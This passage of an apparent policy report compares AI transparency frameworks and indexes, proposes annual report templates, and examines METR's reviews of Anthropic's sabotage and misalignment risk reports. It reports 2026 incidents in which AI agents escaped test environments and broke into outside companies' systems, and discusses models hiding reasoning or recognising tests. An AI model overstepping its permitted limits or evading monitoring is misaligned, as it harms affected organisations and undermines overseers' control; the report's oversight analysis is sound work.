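The OECD launched a second version in May 2026 and promoted it by saying that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices" (OECD, 2026). *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, mostly checklists followed by space for an explanation. Companies first state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and the form marks which questions suit each role. Its design follows two of the recommendations that Bogen and colleagues made in January.

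Tick boxes make some gaps easier to see. Under the opening question, a company can now tick one box to say it has an internal classification of risks, and another to say it has set capability thresholds beyond which it requires extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably tick both, which would correct the false impression their 2025 answers gave. Companies describe the thresholds in prose under a separate question.

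Boxes on a form can also turn a vague assurance into a checkable claim. In 2025 OpenAI told the OECD that it tested in environments "which meet high security standards", with restricted access, logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The 2025 answer may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but it contained no detail that would have helped an outsider judge the danger of an escape. The new form has separate boxes for isolating tests from external networks and for restricting the tests' internet access. An auditor could check either claim against the company's systems.

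A box records only whether a company has a practice, not how well it carries it out. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries examined GPT-4o before release, but a company that hired one consultant for an afternoon could tick the same box for independent testing. An empty box could mean that the company lacks the practice, considers it irrelevant or prefers not to discuss it. On security, the form also lets companies skip the boxes and describe their approach in their own words. Comparing the strength of two companies' tests would require common rules on what to report about each test, which STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, aims to provide.

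Bogen and colleagues also recommended that companies disclose whether an outsider had audited any part of their submission, when, and with what result. The OECD did not include a question about this in the new form.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), researchers at Stanford and other universities scored companies instead of letting them score themselves. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others can build products. The index divides transparency into 100 specific yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies.

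The team derived its indicators from earlier research on AI transparency. The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. For each one, the team writes a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Because these set the standard an answer has to meet, the indicators are much closer to a template than the first Hiroshima form was.

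Companies can contest their scores. In 2023 the team collected and scored public information, then sent the results to the companies for rebuttal before publishing. In 2024 it asked companies to write the reports themselves and spent several months discussing the answers with their staff. Companies could include previously unpublished information in these reports, so a company that disputed the loss of a point could end up disclosing the information needed to earn it.

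| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six | Revised 100 | 40.69 | 95 |

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy.

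Wan found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, had all done so, while the team had to gather the information itself for the three lowest, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. Wan takes this as a sign that scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put in. Effort is a likely cause, but open companies may also be more willing to write a report, and a research team may miss facts that a company's own staff could find easily. It is therefore unclear from this result how much xAI's score would rise if it wrote its own report.

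Anthropic is an exception to the pattern. Unlike OpenAI, it did not write a report in 2025, yet it satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, and some that OpenAI did not. The two it missed concern rewards for people who find flaws and the retention of users' data. A reader of the two companies' Hiroshima reports would get the opposite impression. Because the team had a fixed standard for each answer, it could give Anthropic credit for information that the company had published elsewhere.

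### Why scores from different years may not match

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan describes as a deterioration. But the team rewrote the indicators between the two editions. It added indicators for new developments and made several others stricter, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford University (2025) therefore asked readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the averages.

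Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company scores 58 because it satisfies 58 indicators. The team then replaces 40 of the original indicators with 40 harder ones. The company had satisfied 30 of the old 40 but satisfies only 12 of the new ones, so its score falls from 58 to 40 even though it discloses exactly what it did before.

Nobody can tell how much of the 17-point fall came from the stricter list of indicators without scoring the same disclosures against both lists. Statisticians use a similar overlap when they change the basket of goods in a price index. The mix of companies also changed, with low scorers such as xAI entering for the first time, and the team went back to gathering some of the information itself.

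There is still good evidence that some companies became less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, and in 2025 it disclosed none of them. Changes in rank are more informative than changes in the average, because every company faced the same new list of indicators. Amazon lost 2 points between the editions and Anthropic 5, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder indicators alone are unlikely to explain such different losses. Mistral may have fallen partly because it submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, though Anthropic made the same change and lost little.

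### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to judge how safely companies behave. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. The evidence came from published documents, safety test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven researchers and governance experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

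| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group | C+ |
| OpenAI | Middle group | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | Middle group | C |
| Meta | Middle group | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- |
| Alibaba | Middle group | D- |
| xAI | Bottom group | F |
| DeepSeek | Middle group | F |
| Mistral | Bottom group | F |
| IBM | 95, the highest score | Not graded |

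The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling far more capable AI. The highest grade there was a D+. The panel also criticised safety frameworks for lacking measurable thresholds and truly independent audits.

Experts can notice that a published threshold is too lax, which a yes-or-no indicator would miss, but their grades are harder for outsiders to reproduce. Each panellist decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed that Meta deserved a D+ or split between a C and an F. The indicators also reflect the institute's own concerns. For example, a company can earn credit for answering the institute's survey or for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

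The institute kept 35 of its previous indicators and added two, so its grades are easier to compare over time than the 2025 transparency scores. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

xAI and Mistral do badly in both indexes, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the panel relied largely on what companies publish. It could hardly credit a careful test that a company had kept secret. Filing a Hiroshima report is even one of the 37 indicators, which means that a one-sentence answer nobody has verified can still count in a company's favour.

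### Gaps, comparisons and conduct

The best-supported benefit of a common form is that it makes gaps easier to see. Someone reading a single system card may not notice a missing subject, but a scorer who asks 13 companies the same 100 questions will. In 2025, none of the 13 adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions. In 2023, no company scored above 54, but at least one company disclosed enough to earn the point on 82 of the 100 indicators. That undermines the excuse that most of this information is impossible to publish. The first Hiroshima form was less useful for finding gaps because companies could fill it in with links or general assurances instead of real answers.

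The evidence suggests that comparability depends on how tightly the form defines an answer. Within one edition of the transparency index, a reader can fairly compare what two companies disclose. The 2025 Hiroshima answers did not allow such comparisons. The new boxes should help readers compare whether a practice exists, but not how good it is. The OECD planned to include reports it received by September 1, 2026 in its next review, which may give a first indication of whether the new version works better.

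Bogen and colleagues suggest that some companies would resist a stricter form because it could expose weaknesses relative to their competitors. They also describe interviews by University of Tokyo researchers with 11 participating organisations, in which a proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections.

There is less evidence on companies' conduct, and most of it concerns what they publish. In the 2024 edition of the index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for producing the report. The index therefore had an effect, although at least some of it did not last. Wan notes that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index all ranked in the middle, and suggests that large companies try to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

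The Hiroshima form seems to have had some effect inside companies. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that participants reported several internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues think that filling in the form can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in its policies. This is plausible, particularly for smaller firms, but the evidence comes mainly from organisations that chose to take part. Outside pressure is probably weak. About half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, even though the researchers had recruited them through professional networks where awareness should be relatively high.

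No one knows whether any of these forms has made a model safer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. They did so while the institute was grading them. They might have weakened their pledges further without this scrutiny, but there is no comparison group to test this.

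### The objection that disclosure is not safety

A common objection to a transparency index is that it rewards paperwork. IBM's score of 95 measures how much the company discloses, and was not meant as evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's. A company gets a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, whether they are strict or reckless, and the same credit for disclosing how much water it used in training. A developer could therefore raise its score considerably without running any more safety tests.

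The objection is a good reason not to choose a model by its transparency score, but a weaker reason to abandon the index, because outsiders need the disclosures to assess safety. If a company publishes a reassuring test result but withholds the questions and the method, even an expert panel has little to judge. Readers can take a low score as a warning that such evidence is missing, although they cannot tell from it whether the company is dangerous or careful and secretive.

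A more serious limitation is that the index team scores what companies disclose without access to the records behind it. If a developer understated the computing power it used, the team could award the point for a false figure. A standard form would make that error easier for an auditor to find by providing a definite number to check against the company's records, but the form alone cannot reveal it.

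## What an annual report should contain

A specific number helps an auditor or a customer only if every company counts the same thing in the same way. Since 2024, researchers and one developer have set out what companies should report, in proposals that range from 100 facts about a model and its developer to a detailed checklist for one kind of safety test.

### The main proposals

Regular transparency reports began with internet companies. Google published its first in 2010, listing more than 1,200 government requests to remove content or hand over information, and by 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined the strengths and weaknesses of these reports before designing a version for AI in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*. They found that each platform chose which figures to include and how to calculate them, which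 made platforms hard to compare, and that outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures.

"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" proposes that outsiders choose what the reports contain. Every developer would report on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and explain how it calculated its figures. A company that declined to answer would leave the field in the report blank and, where possible, say why, as OpenAI did when it withheld the size of GPT-4. Most developers disclosed so little at the time that the paper's sample report had to combine material from nine of them.

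Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a much lighter duty. Large developers would publish a framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The proposal would leave most details to the companies, because Anthropic thought evaluation methods become outdated within months and rigid government standards would be counterproductive. California's SB 53 has much the same design. Anthropic has since concluded, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need to do more.

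*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and specifies 28 details that a company should give about a single kind of test. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of scored questions or tasks) that test abilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons. A company has to explain which threat the test concerns, how it wrote and graded the questions, how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability, and what the score means. A reviewer awards a full point, half a point or nothing for each detail. The points are only for reporting, so a company can earn full marks for a poor test if it gives enough information for readers to see the test's flaws.

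None of these three proposals focuses on how companies use their own models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* covers much of this topic with 15 questions on what internal models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. It proposes a separate periodic report instead of a section in each system card, because a system card would probably omit internal work unrelated to the new model. The paper suggests reporting every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. An annual report could show the figures from all four quarters side by side.

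### An outline in twelve parts

An annual report that combined these proposals could have the following parts. The proposals don't specify many of the units, so some of the definitions here are only one reasonable choice.

| Part | Unit or definition that permits comparison | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every model that outsiders used, or that did research, training or infrastructure work inside the company, with the date of first use | Outsiders for public models, an auditor for internal ones |
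| Computing power | Operations used to train each model, and the internal share of all operations spent running models, by month | An auditor, from data-centre records |
| Risk assessments | For each risk, the conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, and the days between the last test result and release | Outsiders can judge the argument, an auditor the dates and evidence |
| Evaluations | Score, number of questions, tools, attempts, resource limits, model version, and the threshold with its date | Outsiders can repeat public tests on public models, an auditor can check the rest |
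| Tests of safeguards | Hours spent trying to defeat each safeguard, and the share of attempts that succeeded | Outsiders in part, an auditor more fully |
| Incidents | Each event in which a model went beyond its permitted limits, with dates and the number of outside organisations affected | An auditor for recorded events, nobody for events the company never noticed |
| Security | Number of people able to copy the most capable model's weights, and serious flaws found and still open | An auditor, in confidence |
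| Governance | Each departure from the framework, with its date, reason and approver | An auditor |
| Outside involvement | Each assessor's name, dates, access and payment, and whether the company could block publication | The assessor, or an auditor from the contract |
| Use and impact | Monthly users, and the estimated share of conversations that break the rules | Mostly only the company, because conversations are private |
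| Corrections | Each figure changed since last year, with the old value, the new one and the cause | Outsiders can compare the reports, an auditor can look for missing corrections |
| Redactions | Number of passages removed from each part, the reason, and who saw the full text | An auditor who has both versions |

The form has to specify one unit for computing power. The paper on internal deployments would let companies measure internal use in operations, processor-hours or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Suppose staff generate 10% of a company's tokens, but on a large internal model that needs six times as many operations per token as the public one. Internal use is then 10% of the total in tokens and 40% in operations. Two companies with identical internal use could therefore truthfully report 10% and 40%.

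The paper also suggests using the average for the month before publication. A company that knew which month counted could postpone its heaviest internal work, so reporting twelve monthly figures would be safer. Competitors might learn something about a company's plans from these figures, and the paper warns that news of a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up. An annual report reduces this problem a little, because most of its figures are months old.

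For risk assessments, McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report notable internal disagreements and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. The number of days is easy to compare. A long interval does not prove that staff used it well, but releasing a model the day after its last dangerous-capability test raises doubts about whether they had enough time to interpret the results.

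The count of rule-breaking conversations needs similar care. A company that is bad at detecting violations will catch few and look as if it has few. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the total from a random sample of conversations, as some social media companies do for hate speech. An auditor could check how the company drew the sample, but would usually have to rely on the company's reading of private conversations.

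Anthropic's proposed certificate would tell readers whether a developer claims to follow its framework. A list of departures from the framework would be more useful, because it would show whether a test ran two days late or never ran. The report should also include a dated log of changes to the framework. Without one, readers have to compare versions to find unannounced edits, which are the subject of *Silent Revision* (2026).

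Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, which makes it hard for readers to judge what the evaluators' work was worth. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators summarise the terms of their engagement and any limits on their access, independence or freedom to report. It also warns about contracts that let a developer stop publication, since the developer could then respond to a bad result by disclosing only that a review took place. Evaluators could also state whether the redactions are material to their conclusions. That would help readers more than a count of blacked-out passages, because a short redaction can matter more than a long one.

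### Two scores of 60%

In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, give their models the same 100 questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. Each system card reports a score of 60%, and a customer reasonably concludes that the models are equally capable.

| Template field | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 60% |
| Tools | None | Search of scientific papers |
| Attempts | One per question | Five per question, correct if any one is right |
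| Threshold for extra safeguards | 50% | 70% |
| When the company set the threshold | Before the test | After seeing the results |
| Decision | Adds safeguards | Releases without them |

The field for number of attempts affects the comparison most. Birch counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If its model had the same chance on every question and each attempt were independent, a chance of about 17% per attempt would be enough to score 60%, since 1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵ is roughly 0.6. Under the same assumptions, Alder's model, at 60% per attempt, would score about 99% by Birch's rule.

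Real models reliably answer some questions correctly and never answer others correctly, so extra attempts usually help less than this. If a model got each question either always right or always wrong, five attempts would add nothing. Birch's single-attempt score is therefore between 17% and 60%, even with a search tool that Alder's model did not have. Alder's model is probably more capable.

The more relevant scoring method depends on the threat. Someone who can test each answer gains an advantage from having five attempts, but a novice who cannot recognise the correct answer gains much less.

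The threshold fields show why the same score led to opposite decisions. Birch may have had a good reason for choosing 70%, but a company that sets the threshold after seeing the result can always set it just above the score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they fixed the threshold beforehand, and in their example of a good answer, the developer had registered it in advance with an outside party. Outside readers have to trust Alder's answer of "before", but an auditor could check the dated internal document.

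The fields let readers see that the two scores differ in meaning, but not convert one into the other. Readers could do that only if both companies also tested their models under at least one common condition, such as no tools and a single attempt, alongside their own best effort to bring out the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate how much test conditions can matter with a fictional model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and the best of five attempts counts.

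Bommasani and colleagues describe how Google compared its Gemini model's result on a general-knowledge test with GPT-4's, although the two models were tested under different conditions. Gemini received 32 worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, while GPT-4 received five examples and no such instructions.

### What a common incident table would add

Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Each company released different facts at a different pace, so readers had trouble comparing the cases.

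OpenAI (2026) first described the attack on Hugging Face on July 21 and called its findings preliminary. The Record noted that OpenAI had not said which data the agent had accessed or how long it had been inside before anyone detected it. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. At the end of August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27 and that staff on call had decided not to stop the test.

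Meta disclosed its case on August 5 in a statement that Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called "very brief and vague". Meta promised a full account later, according to Fortune (2026). Two days after the disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to request a timeline and ask how and when it had detected the break-in, when it had told the victim, whether it knew the full extent, and whether anything similar had happened before. These are ordinary questions about any security breach, and without any letter from a senator, a standard form would have included them for all four companies.

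Google's case dates from May, and *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported it in September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes Google as confirming details that the Wall Street Journal had already published.

Anthropic gave the fullest set of dates. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its test records on July 23, found three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. But in September Anthropic had to revise several parts of this account:

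| Field | July 30 report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Test runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Records searched | 141,006 test runs | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
| Company's explanation | Mainly an operational failure | Also misaligned behaviour: the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident while collecting material for METR, its outside reviewer. It also withdrew its earlier claims about what its models had believed, which had relied too much on the models' own statements. A careful company can make mistakes like these when it publishes quickly. An annual table would show the old and new entries side by side, so a reader who had seen only the July report would learn that it was out of date.

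The incident report template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) is a suitable starting point. It links a first report, follow-ups and a final report under one number. It has separate dates for when the incident began, when someone detected it and when the system was working normally again, and companies mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. A company could therefore file early, before it is certain of the details.

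A table for security tests would also need fields for how each problem was discovered and why the model could reach the internet. The first, which *FLARE-AI* (2026) includes in its comparison of existing reporting forms, would show whether the company found the problem in its own records or learned of it from a victim or a journalist. The second is needed because the reasons vary. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traces the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment. In another case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions. A simple count would not separate these failures, which need different repairs.

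The table should also state what happened to the victim's systems, using options such as "viewed", "copied", "altered" or "unknown". The OECD's public incident monitor has two AI-generated entries on the Meta case, neither of which the OECD presents as its official view. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered the other company's systems and classes that as harm. A record filed by Meta would at least give the public one answer that the company is responsible for.

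Even with all these fields, the number of incidents is a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that searches harder will find more. Dividing by the number of records searched doesn't solve the problem unless everyone searches the same kind of record. Anthropic's July figures give a rate of one affected run in about 23,500, and its September figures give one in about 69 million, although the September findings were worse. The rate fell because the second search included huge numbers of records unrelated to hacking. A fair rate would count only security tests in which the model could have reached the internet.

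An auditor could check the dates against alerts, logs and emails, and sample the records to see whether the search had missed anything. The victims could confirm some of the effects. A break-in will still go unreported if neither the company nor the victim noticed it and no record survives.

### Objections to a standard form

Anthropic's worry that a rigid form would soon become outdated is reasonable. Even the paper on internal deployments, which recommends reporting scores on two well-known tests of research and programming skill, notes that the best models may be close to the maximum score on both. But STREAM standardises what a company reports about a test and leaves the choice of test open, so a developer can adopt a better one without waiting for a new form. Scores on different tests are still not comparable, however.

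McCaslin and colleagues call their standard version 1 and expect to revise it. When a question changes, companies could answer both the old and new versions for one year to avoid the break in comparisons that occurred in the transparency index.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid it by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask about the experience of the people who wrote a test instead of how the company developed it. They had five people use a draft to score two real model reports, then clarified its wording. Specific questions make an empty answer easier to spot, but they can't make a company run a demanding test. The paper on internal deployments also notes that companies may treat any list as the most they need to do. It could help to add an open question about anything else a reasonable reader would want to know, especially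 if an auditor could challenge a blank answer.

The need for secrecy can justify leaving some details out of a public report, but it is a weak reason not to record them. STREAM lets a developer omit dangerous or proprietary information if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen it and provides a statement for the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with such bodies. An annual report could have a public version, a fuller one for regulators, and a restricted annex for specialists, all with the same numbered fields. Readers of the public version would then know that a withheld answer exists and who has seen it.

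Tiered access does less to address companies' fear of embarrassment. The paper on internal deployments acknowledges that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. A closer look can make the company look worse. Anthropic found another incident while collecting records for METR, and its fuller analysis produced a less flattering explanation. Reporting how extensively a company searched, alongside the number of incidents it found, would give a thorough company some credit for looking.

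System cards contain only part of this material, though some companies will object that they already contain most of it. They do include most of the test scores, and the annual report could reproduce those tables from dated copies. But a system card published in spring cannot include an incident discovered in August, a year's total of departures from the framework, or a correction to itself. According to the paper on internal deployments, most of the burden would come in the first year, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them.

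The extra work would still be considerable. When Bommasani and colleagues compared their 100 indicators with six government policies in 2024, 57 of the indicators appeared in none of them. A first edition could start with the items that cost least to report. For internal models, the 2026 paper nominates four:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how far internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
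- which safeguards apply
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews

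## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Even the most detailed form does not let outsiders check a company's answers against its records. Since October 2025, Anthropic has let METR do part of that checking. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times, each time with access to nonpublic material, and has published its opinion. These reviews are the most direct evidence in AI of what an outside reader adds to a company's own report.

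### What Anthropic claims and what it has promised

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The report was practice for duties that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose.

The latest edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and is 186 pages long. It covers misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other forms of misalignment. The section also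 includes a review of its argument written by Claude, the model family the report assesses.

An earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to seek feedback from outside experts on its reports about models' abilities and safeguards. That commitment did not require Anthropic to show the experts its evidence or let them publish anything. In September 2026, Anthropic promised more, and a month later its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

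### Who pays METR

METR gets most of its funding from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR does not need Anthropic's money.

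METR uses large amounts of free tokens from the developers it assesses. Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, and relying on free tokens is at least a mild form of dependence. METR depends much more on access, which only Anthropic can grant.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR. METR has published criticism despite these ties, but nobody can know what a reviewer with weaker ties would have written.

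In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

| Anthropic's report | METR's review | Delay after publication | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 28, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | None | Drafts, internal documents, written answers, calls with staff |
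| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 29 days | Unredacted report, other materials, written answers |
| February 2026 risk report, section on automated research | May 8, 2026 | Over two months | The report and some non-public evidence |
| August 14, 2026 risk report, section on misalignment | October 20, 2026 | 67 days | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
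| August 14, 2026 risk report, section on automated research | November 5, 2026 | 83 days | Private version, internal data, interviews |

### The pilot review

METR received a draft of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on August 20, 2025, and reviewed it for about ten weeks before the report and METR's review came out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team and some evidence from internal tests. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the models, for example that nobody had trained a model to hide a dangerous ability.

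METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and accepted Anthropic's conclusion on all nine routes to harm in the report. Its main disagreement was about the reasoning the models write out before they answer. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought a model might act on simple misaligned tendencies without writing anything down. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR still considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

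METR's most valuable contribution came from a follow-up question about whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic had first answered that the pressure was negligible. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The company's first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and without METR's question Anthropic might well have published a report that relied on it.

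METR's draft review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. Almost none of this improvement was visible to the public, so someone comparing the published report with the published review would underestimate the review's effect.

Anthropic made small redactions, mainly about how it trains its models, and METR thought them justified. The only redacted information that mattered to METR's conclusions was the estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. It had also planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, which METR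 was not free to publish.

Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would use this step only to protect confidential information. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have stopped a developer determined to game METR's review.

### Two reviews in early 2026

METR wrote two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one of the public version of February 11 and one of a revision that Anthropic shared on March 3. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and redacted five passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the February version generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. Anthropic soon agreed to change the public report, and METR (2026) expected the update to follow the March version.

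METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research and development (R&D). METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low, though it did not find that the conclusion was wrong. Anthropic again planned changes, and METR published a second version of its review to account for them.

The February section contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the models. The report only summarized the results. Readers might therefore have wrongly taken the lack of redactions to mean that all the evidence had been published.

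### Misalignment in the August report

Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

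The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR accepted little of the reassurance in Anthropic's report, and a customer who read only that report would not have known this. Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do great harm covertly, probably do not have severe hidden misalignment, and face safeguards that would probably stop much of the harm. In METR's view, the case for low risk depends mostly on the first claim, which weakens as models become more capable. The same "low" rating could therefore be right in July and wrong a year later, even if Anthropic's safeguards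 did not get worse.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the pilot report, METR had found the redactions harmless on balance. This time the public version gave a more favourable impression than the full one, which only someone who had read both could have known.

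### Automated research in the August report

If AI systems speed up AI research enough, new dangers could appear faster than companies and governments can respond. Anthropic's policy therefore sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In August the company kept its rating for the risk at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, found Anthropic less confident in that rating than it had been in February, because the models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests.

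In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

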